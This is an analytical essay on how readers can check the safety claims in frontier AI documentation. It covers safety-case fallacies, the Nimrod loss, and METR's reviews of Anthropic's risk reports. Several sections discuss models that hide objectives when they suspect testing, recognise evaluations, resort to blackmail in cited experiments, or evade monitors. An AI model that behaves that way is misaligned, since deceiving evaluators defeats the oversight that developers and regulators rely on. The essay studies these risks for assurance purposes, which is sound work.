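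Samadi (2026) writes in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that developers' system cards, frameworks and risk reports "do not verify model safety by themselves". Samadi wants readers to be able to identify each claim's subject, scope, threat, threshold and evidence, and the decision that depends on it, so that the claim can be "assessed rather than merely received". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially in meaning from another's. In safety engineering, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) conclude in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that safety cases, as informal arguments, "are prone to several forms of fallacious reasoning".

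Samadi proposes a way of scoring public documents, and Greenwell and colleagues propose a list of faults for reviewers to look for. Both are useful only if readers can sometimes get the argument out of the text, and neither paper goes as far as calling prose unverifiable.

### A red-teaming paragraph taken apart

Suppose a developer published this invented paragraph:

> Twelve biosecurity experts spent four weeks trying to get the model to help them plan and produce a biological weapon. Its answers contained errors, and the experts found nothing in them that was not already in public sources. We conclude that the model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon.

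The developer has stated three premises:

1. Twelve experts tried for four weeks to get help.
2. The model's answers contained errors.
3. The answers contained nothing that was not already public.

All three can be true and the conclusion false. A reader who accepts the conclusion has to add at least six more premises:

4. The experts covered every stage at which an attacker might want help.
5. They drew out the best help the model can give.
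6. The developer will release the version they tested, with the same tools and safeguards.
7. Attackers with more time, or in greater numbers, would not do much better.
8. The errors would defeat an attacker, who could not spot and correct them.
9. Information that is already public cannot be meaningful help.

Some of these are doubtful. Twelve experts working full time for four weeks put in about 1,900 hours. If a service has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends two hours on the same attempt, those users put in 2,000 hours. The experts may still have been much better at it, but the developer would have to argue that.

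Greenwell and colleagues use the term "arguing from ignorance" for concluding that something does not exist because nobody has found it. They don't count it as a fallacy if the writer cites a sufficiently exhaustive search. So whether the paragraph is sound depends on how thoroughly the experts searched, which the developer left out.

The phrase "meaningful help" is also ambiguous. One reader may take it to mean giving an expert something that public sources do not contain. Under that definition, public information cannot be meaningful help, and the experts' finding bears directly on the conclusion. Another reader may take it to mean making an untrained person much more likely to succeed. Public information then counts as meaningful help, because a model can gather scattered facts, explain them and answer questions when something goes wrong. Experts cannot measure that kind of help by trying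 the model themselves, since they already know what a beginner would need to learn.

If the developer had also given untrained people a harmless laboratory exercise, and 10% had finished it with a search engine and 30% with the model, every factual sentence in the paragraph would still be true. The model would pass if the paragraph is about experts but fail if it is about beginners. If the developer meant experts and a regulator approved the paragraph thinking it meant beginners, they would have agreed on the wording but not on what it claims.

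The missing premise can go unnoticed without anyone being dishonest or careless. The developer's staff may have discussed beginners so often that they didn't see it was missing, and the regulator's staff may have filled it in without realizing.

### What two reviewers found in three real cases

Greenwell and colleagues, who worked at the University of Virginia and NASA, suspected that faulty reasoning was common in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each case independently, marked every piece of reasoning they thought faulty, and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

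| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Faults marked by reviewer A | Faults marked by reviewer B | Final list, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

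Most of the faults were ordinary. In the case for flying aircraft closer together, the writers gave four premises for the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three established only that someone had specified parts of the training. In the whole-airspace case, the writers argued that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, but overlooked the handover of aircraft between controllers in different regions. In the waste case, the writers claimed to have treated uncertainties pessimistically but cited no evidence of it.

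The two reviewers found few of the same faults. In the case with 29 faults, they had only four in common, and even that overstates their agreement, because 15 of the 29 were repetitions of one bad inference. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A stopped after the first few. If the repeated inference counts once, there were 15 separate faults, and the only one both reviewers caught was that inference. Each reviewer marked two instances of ambiguous or misleading language, with no overlap. Greenwell and colleagues think the two had trouble agreeing on which language was ambiguous, and that reviewer A found a wider variety of faults because reviewer A had more experience with logic.

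This is good support for the idea that careful readers take different things from the same argument, though perhaps not in the way the fourth step suggests. The reviewers agreed on what was faulty once they had compared notes. They had mostly overlooked faults rather than held firm, conflicting views. A regulator could miss fewer faults by using several reviewers. In the 29-fault case, either reviewer working alone would have missed at least 11 of the marked faults.

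The study was small, however, and both reviewers were looking for fallacies and expected to find them. The three cases were not a random sample, and the two airspace cases were preliminary versions. Greenwell and colleagues judged only the form of the arguments, so the counts don't show that any of the three systems was dangerous.

The results also complicate the argument against prose. Both reviewers found the prose case the most convincing, and 43 of the 45 faults were in diagrams. These results do not show that diagrams are worse. The airspace cases were mostly prose, but the reviewers read only the diagrams, so the missing reasons may have been in the text. Drawing the argument may also have made its faults easier to see. The study cannot separate these explanations because each system had a different author, subject and format.

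Greenwell and colleagues planned a series of controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would review safety arguments, some with fallacies planted in them. One group would have the team's list of 33 fallacies and the other would not, and the researchers would count how many faulty arguments each group detected. Their 2006 paper describes the plan but reports no results.

Fifteen years later, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, still found very little research evaluating safety case methods. They sketched a study comparing three ways of assuring the same kind of aircraft software: a safety case drawn in GSN, a table of hazards, and the free-text summary that an aviation software standard calls for. Researchers would ask whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli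 and his co-authors admitted that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. For now, regulators choosing between diagrams and text are relying mainly on professional opinion.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, took off on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after the aircraft had refuelled in the air. Within a minute the fire had breached the hull. The crew sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar, but a Harrier pilot flying above them soon reported that the aircraft had exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

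The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in a bay near the fuel tanks. Engineers had created the danger through changes to the aircraft in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The crew could not get to the bay, which had no system for putting out a fire.

The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before at a cost of about £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice.

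The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave to find out what had gone wrong, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to its executive summary (reproduced by Parallel Project Training in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, H73, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company had written little more than a vague recommendation for further work.

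Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off too. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports the finding that QinetiQ's task manager signed off reports, or approved their sign-off, without having read them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

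Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He thought the Nimrod's safety case failed because almost everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the work became a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base knew the aircraft best, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

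He found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were too long, repetitive and hard to understand, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Consultants had padded some to justify their invoices. Auditors checked whether the company had followed the right process, not whether the case was any good. Lord Cullen, whose report on Piper Alpha had brought safety cases to the North Sea, heard a similar complaint from a former railway inspector when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

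The Nimrod is the standard example of a safety case that failed on paper, but it is not a clear example of prose hiding a fault, because the reports plainly marked a catastrophic fire hazard "Open". Anyone who had read them and counted the open hazards could have seen that the top claim did not follow. The length and dullness of the paperwork, the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and BAE Systems' presentation all made that less likely. A clearer layout might have helped a reader, but the independent adviser signed without reading the reports.

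Inspectors who read a document can still miss a great deal. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose mishandled meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher's written safety plan contained false statements, including a physically impossible claim about cooling meat, and left out bought-in products, the source of the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected the business noticed none of these faults.

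### Leveson's argument about confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the trouble starts with the writer's goal. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe. Someone writing such an argument knows the conclusion before starting, and will tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook other evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identifies, and notes that her problems closely match those Haddon-Cave found.

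The bias can spread to the reviewer. On a safety engineers' mailing list in 2014, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that safety cases lead regulators to think like the people presenting the evidence, when they should be acting as adversaries. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a possible result, a "Paperwork Culture" whose members write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

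If Leveson is right, missing premises are more serious than they look. A reader who expects the model in the red-teaming paragraph to be harmless will assume that the experts were thorough and that the errors would stop an attacker, while one who expects it to be dangerous will ask for evidence of both.

Several engineers disagreed with her. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if the bias were such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer from it "in spades". A message in a follow-up discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, added that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to authorities that require safety cases. Its writer saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached the two kinds of submission.

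These replies show that confirmation bias is not obviously worse under safety cases than under other systems, but assessors could be equally biased under all of them. The replies also rest on the experience of a few practitioners, and neither Leveson nor her critics have measured the bias.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), part of the same discussion, raises a different objection, that a badly flawed argument does not prove the system is unsafe, and that people who infer that it does are often wrong. This is correct, and it applies to every fault that Greenwell and colleagues found. But a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, can withhold approval until the developer fixes a flaw in the argument, without having to show that the system is dangerous.

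Researchers who favour safety cases have conceded part of Leveson's point. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult to produce and may be impossible.

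The usual remedy is to have someone look for reasons the system might be unsafe. Haddon-Cave quotes two York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who wanted writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and to point out where it still needed work. He proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" for the same reason. His proposal differs from Clymer and colleagues' risk case, in which outsiders argue against the developer. Changing the name is easy but probably achieves little by itself. OpenAI's rule that a colleague must write a dissenting report answers Leveson more directly, because it assigns someone to look for the evidence that the main author would overlook.

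### Numbered prose, cross-examination and diagrams

Courts decide important matters on the basis of prose. In a civil case, each side states its claims in numbered paragraphs, the other side admits or denies them one at a time, and lawyers question the witnesses. If a witness says that a model gives "no meaningful help", a lawyer can ask, "Help to whom?" Haddon-Cave used documents and witnesses in a similar way, and in less than two years he established which hazards the Nimrod's safety case had left open, who had known about them, and who had signed.

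Prose itself does not prevent verification. Courts can verify written claims because the reader can question the writer and an opponent has a reason to find the gaps. The AI Office can question a developer, and OpenAI's senior leaders can question a training team. A member of the public reading a system card can question neither and has to guess what the developer meant.

Reviewers can also use a checklist to partly make up for the lack of structure. Samadi's method has eight categories, such as the threat, the evidence and the remaining risk, each scored from 0 to 4. Samadi tried it on a passage in which OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning for major releases. The passage scored 3 for scope, because OpenAI partly decides which releases are major, and 2 for evidence about capabilities, because OpenAI promises results without describing its methods in detail. The scores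 come from one person, though, and a second scorer might well disagree, as reviewers A and B did.

Diagrams solve less than they appear to. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts yards long, and warned of "false comfort in complexity". Kelly, who helped to develop the method, listed "the illusion of pictures" among the traps in writing safety cases. He warned that coloured, hyperlinked charts make both the author and the reader overconfident. Another of his examples could have appeared in a chart for the Nimrod. A box contains the claim that the company has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, and refers the reader to the hazard log, but the log shows that the position is less simple.

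A diagram would improve the red-teaming paragraph somewhat. If the developer put the claim "no meaningful help" in a rectangle and joined it directly to a circle containing the experts' report, a trained reviewer would see that no argument connected them, as Feakins and colleagues saw in the cyber template. But the diagram would not supply the six missing premises, and "meaningful help" would still be ambiguous. Translating the case into a formal language would force the writer to state more, although Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suspect that too much formality can hide uncertainties that are hard to formalise.

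A developer could also simply write better prose. This makes the document longer, which seems to conflict with Haddon-Cave's demand for safety cases that are succinct and light on documents. Cullen's advice after Ladbroke Grove resolves most of the conflict: keep the argument in the safety case, and point to where the reader can find the details. The part of the invented case that concerns beginners might then read:

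> 1. "Meaningful help" means help that at least doubles the share of untrained people who can complete our practice exercise.
> 2. The completion rate was 10% among 200 people using a search engine and 12% among 200 people using the model as released.
> 3. We assume that success in the exercise predicts success with a real weapon. Annex B gives our reasons and two experts' objections.
> 4. We assume that real attackers would not get much more help from the model than our participants did. Annex C describes the training and tools we gave participants.

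A reader can now dispute this line by line. One may think doubling is far too generous a limit for a weapon that could kill thousands. Another may ask whether 200 people in each group are enough, and work out that the true difference is unlikely to exceed about eight percentage points, less than the ten that doubling would require. An expert can read Annex B and side with the objectors. None of them can tell from the page whether 12% is the figure the developer's staff recorded.

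## Checking the evidence: what outsiders can see

To check the 12% figure, an outsider would need the records of the practice exercise or enough access to the model to rerun the exercise. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. If 30% of the participants had actually finished the exercise with the model's help, the rewritten case would be just as clear, but its conclusion would be wrong. Most leaf claims in an AI safety case concern tests that a company ran on its own models with its own tools, so readers of a published case can rarely repeat those tests.

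### What stands between a reader and the evidence

Anthropic's risk reports illustrate the difficulty well, because METR has read fuller versions than the public has and published reviews of them. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long. The dangers it rates include misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Redaction can change how strong a claim looks. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the company's estimate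 was to two.

Readers often cannot test the model either. The August report covers "Model 2", which Anthropic used only internally. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but they get it with its safeguards on and usually cannot give it the extra training that a thorough test of dangerous abilities requires.

Even a complete set of results depends on choices that the tester may not mention. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, and cited a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers cannot find if they see only the total. METR also objected to the small sample, the framing of the survey and the coarse answer options. It would probably have rejected the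 conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The company may also be wrong about its own safeguards. By August, Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then changed its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. Readers of the February report could not have found the gap, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

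Evidence also goes out of date. The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July. By the time METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, METR had already reported on tests of Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model that the August report did not cover.

Access to records solves some of these problems, but even accurate records can be misleading. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the records will make them look better behaved than they are.

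### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments now want evidence of properties that nobody can establish by observing a model's behaviour. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the inference to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The claim in the invented biosecurity paragraph is fragile in both ways. The rewritten version sets out its inference much better, but an outsider still cannot check its figures.

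Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap on a five-step scale of access. At the lowest step, a checker can only observe the model's behaviour. The next steps are documents, partial access to the model's inner workings ("grey-box"), full access ("white-box"), and access embedded in the state. For each law or code, *A* is the level of access that the accepted evidence assumes, and *V* is the level that independent checkers can get. The gap is how far *V* falls below *A*. The rating is green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if *V* is lower but a suitable access agreement could close the gap, and red if no form of access now in wide use could close it.

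They applied this to 21 entries. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from at least 13 jurisdictions since 2019. The other four, which include California's vetoed SB 1047 and companies' voluntary frameworks, are for comparison. For *V*, they always used the highest access that the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They discuss seven entries in detail.

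| Law or code | Access that the accepted evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Behaviour and documents | Red |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behaviour | Green and amber |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Behaviour | Amber |
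| OECD Recommendation on AI | Behaviour | Amber |

These ratings do not follow from the stated rule. Behaviour is the lowest level on the scale, so *V* cannot be below it, and the Council of Europe and OECD entries should be green. SB 53 assumes the same access as the EU and South Korean laws, yet it alone is red. A diagram in the paper puts SB 53 higher up the scale because of its claims about catastrophic capability, which would explain the red rating but contradicts the table. Seth and Sankarapu may have been rating the hardest claim under each law instead of the evidence the law accepts. They acknowledge that the ratings are partly a matter of judgement and report that the overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed ones.

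SB 53 also requires less than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. A developer does not have to show that its model has no hidden objective if it never claims this. The EU's Code comes closer to what they describe, because a developer must justify its conclusion that the risk of losing control of the model is acceptable.

Seth and Sankarapu make a plainer mistake about penalties. They state that California dropped SB 1047's civil penalties when it passed SB 53, and they call the result a law without "teeth". But SB 53 as enacted allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They may have meant only that SB 1047's penalty scheme was dropped, but most readers would conclude that SB 53 has no fines. SB 53 is one of only four entries that they checked against the original legal text. They are right that SB 53 left out SB 1047's mandatory outside checks, and that omission matters more to the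 audit gap than the size of the fines.

The ratings are therefore a poor guide to which country has the widest gap. Seth and Sankarapu's argument against relying on behavioural tests does not depend on the ratings.

### Why passing every test does not rule out a hidden objective

Suppose a model conceals its objective whenever it suspects that someone is watching, and answers every test question as a harmless model would. Testers would then get the same results from both models, and running more tests of this kind would not help them tell the two apart.

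The size of the problem depends on how well such a model hides. Let *h* be the probability, before testing, that the model has a hidden objective, and *q* the chance that a model with one would pass every test anyway. If a harmless model always passes, the probability of a hidden objective after a pass is

*hq* / (*hq* + 1 − *h*).

If a model has a 5% chance of being deceptive (*h*) and an honest model always passes the test, the effect of a pass depends on how often a deceptive model would pass (*q*). If *q* is 20%, a pass lowers the chance that the model is deceptive to about 1%. If *q* is 100%, the chance stays at 5%. Testers therefore need to know *q* to interpret the result, and they cannot work it out from a series of passes.

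Good behaviour in tests is evidence, but its strength depends on an assumption that the tests do not check. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough for many claims. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, and testers can measure whether a model treats two groups of people differently. But behavioural tests are not enough to show that a model lacks something it might be hiding. In the experiments they cite, leading models resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and could tell tests from real use.

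The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reacted similarly to the system card for Claude Opus 4. If the model were deceptive, nostalgebraist asked, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" Although nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous in practice, very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the card.

A checker who can look inside the model has other evidence. A linear probe is a simple statistical test trained to distinguish one internal state from another, using the numbers that pass through a model as it works. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a contest to uncover a model's hidden objective, in which teams with tools for studying the model's inner workings did better than a team without access to its data.

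These results are promising, but a probe with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 10,000 of every million honest answers. The researchers also knew which answers in their scenarios were deceptive. A developer has no labelled examples of an undiscovered objective, so it would have to argue that a probe trained on known deception also detects the unknown kind.

Independent checkers rarely have the access they would need to run probes at all. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a narrow claim, for instance that its model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons. The developer would supply three kinds of evidence:

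- a probe that detects such requests from the model's internal state;
- an experiment showing which parts of the model, when disabled, make it refuse less often;
- a comparison showing that the relevant mechanism appeared during safety training.

The checker would repeat this work in a sealed computing environment, to keep the model's weights secret, and publish the result even if it was unfavourable. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments of this sort are practical on models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not yet feasible for those above about 400 billion.

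Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to the trial is that a checker may reproduce a probe perfectly even though the probe measures something that plays no part in keeping the model safe. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this less likely. The trial is also limited to claims that a checker can test on its own examples. That includes claims about refusals but probably excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. The trial would therefore give outsiders better evidence for claims they can already partly check, but it would leave the hardest one open. If the method fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments ask developers to prove less.

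### METR's review of the misalignment rating

Anthropic made a claim about hidden aims in its August report, and METR checked it. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous edition. It supported the rating with eight numbered claims, which makes this section of the report more like a safety case than most published documents on AI. In these claims, Anthropic considered its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout their behaviour. It judged its monitoring and safeguards likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knew about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model was misaligned throughout and nobody knew.

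The "very unlikely" claim rests on four smaller claims, and Anthropic stated each only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail together. One of the four is based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, and another on its assessment of the current ones. If models recognise tests and behave well in them, both claims could be wrong for the same reason.

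*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The researchers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

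METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on the models' training or the safeguards around them. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an inability argument and found the arguments from trustworthiness and control less convincing. A reader who heard only that METR agreed would miss the reason, which affects how long the agreement lasts. An inability argument weakens with each more capable model, while a well-founded argument from safeguards might still apply to the next one.

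Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if it existed, which is the problem of the unknown *q*.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because describing what its monitors miss could help someone evade the monitors. But readers can be badly wrong if they assume that redacted passages are as reassuring as the rest of a report.

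A careful member of the public could perhaps have reached much of METR's criticism of the argument alone, since Anthropic openly lists hidden abilities and the recognition of tests among the report's limitations. But METR's lower estimate of the monitoring depended on the withheld examples, so the public could not have reached it. METR's earlier reviews also relied on material that the public lacked. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had left out of its public report on Claude Opus 4.6.

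Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's fuller report on its monitoring, but they did not test the monitoring themselves. Another METR employee had done such testing earlier in the year, spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. According to METR's *Updates*, this turned up several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could hardly have described in a report written before the test.

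METR reviewed the section on automated research separately, with far more internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted the top claim but disagreed with a lower-level one. Those lower-level claims determine what the company should do next, such as repair its monitoring or treat a threshold as reached.

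### Putting evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants public accountability for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

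Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, which the misalignment reviewers could not do. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

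An assessment that METR began in August shows how redaction can affect a published result. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

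Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see that the main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, but they cannot see much of the evidence that persuaded most of the team to settle on a figure near two. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

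Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, especially if faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk, but the company that benefits from the secrecy also decides what to keep secret. METR may say when a finding depends on redacted evidence, which discourages abuse because outsiders will see if a company hides too much. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's judgement without publishing any secrets. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but they would provide this check only if they looked at the same evidence.

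Access alone is not enough. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Findings based on interviews and internal data are hard for others to reproduce, even with the redactions removed.

Inside evaluation also takes a lot of work. The August to October assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, to answer one question about one company. METR can probably afford this, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, but qualified people may be harder to find than money. In a June progress report, METR (2026) favoured periodic assessments of a whole company over separate assessments of each model at release. It considered company-wide assessments much more promising for misalignment.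 They would also spread the work over several models, including those in internal use, though each company would still need its own assessment.

The most serious doubt concerns METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No" in September, a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also housed some laboratory staff. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

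Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's other disclosures. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this and could not insist on the check.

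METR's record partly answers Gyges. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and October, and it told the public how much the company had redacted in November. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do this. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating each time, so its reviews don't show how either side would behave if METR thought a model was too dangerous to use.

The right to publish without a veto partly answers the objection, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. The draft SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and a developer could not send them away after an unwelcome report.

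## Judging how much confidence a case earns

METR doubted whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would probably have given a more dangerous model the same "low" rating, the rating is of little use to anyone who has to act on it.

### Doubt about the argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to distinguish a claim from confidence in that claim. "Tomorrow will be sunny" is a claim about the weather, while "I am 95% confident" is a statement about the forecasting, based for example on a record of predicting sun wrongly one time in twenty. A safety case likewise makes a claim about risk, and the reader has to judge separately how far to trust the argument for it.

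Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two judgements in a formula for the overall risk, *R*:

*R* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Here *p* is the reader's confidence in the argument, *a* is the risk if the argument is correct, and *b* is the risk if it is not. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is one in a million. A reviewer is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the chance is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Meeting the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues sketched would require this reviewer's doubt to fall below one in ten thousand, even if a correct argument meant no risk at all.

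Companies usually express confidence in words, which people interpret differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, when decision-makers disagreed about what "fair chance" meant. Numerical estimates can also mislead. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on estimates that understated the risk, while engineers worried about how the seals would perform in the cold.

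### How doubt adds up

Suppose the top claim follows from *n* leaf claims, and a reader's doubts about them are *d*₁ to *dₙ*, where each doubt is the probability that the claim is false. The argument fails if any leaf claim is false, and the chance of that cannot exceed the sum of the doubts. So:

confidence ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*)

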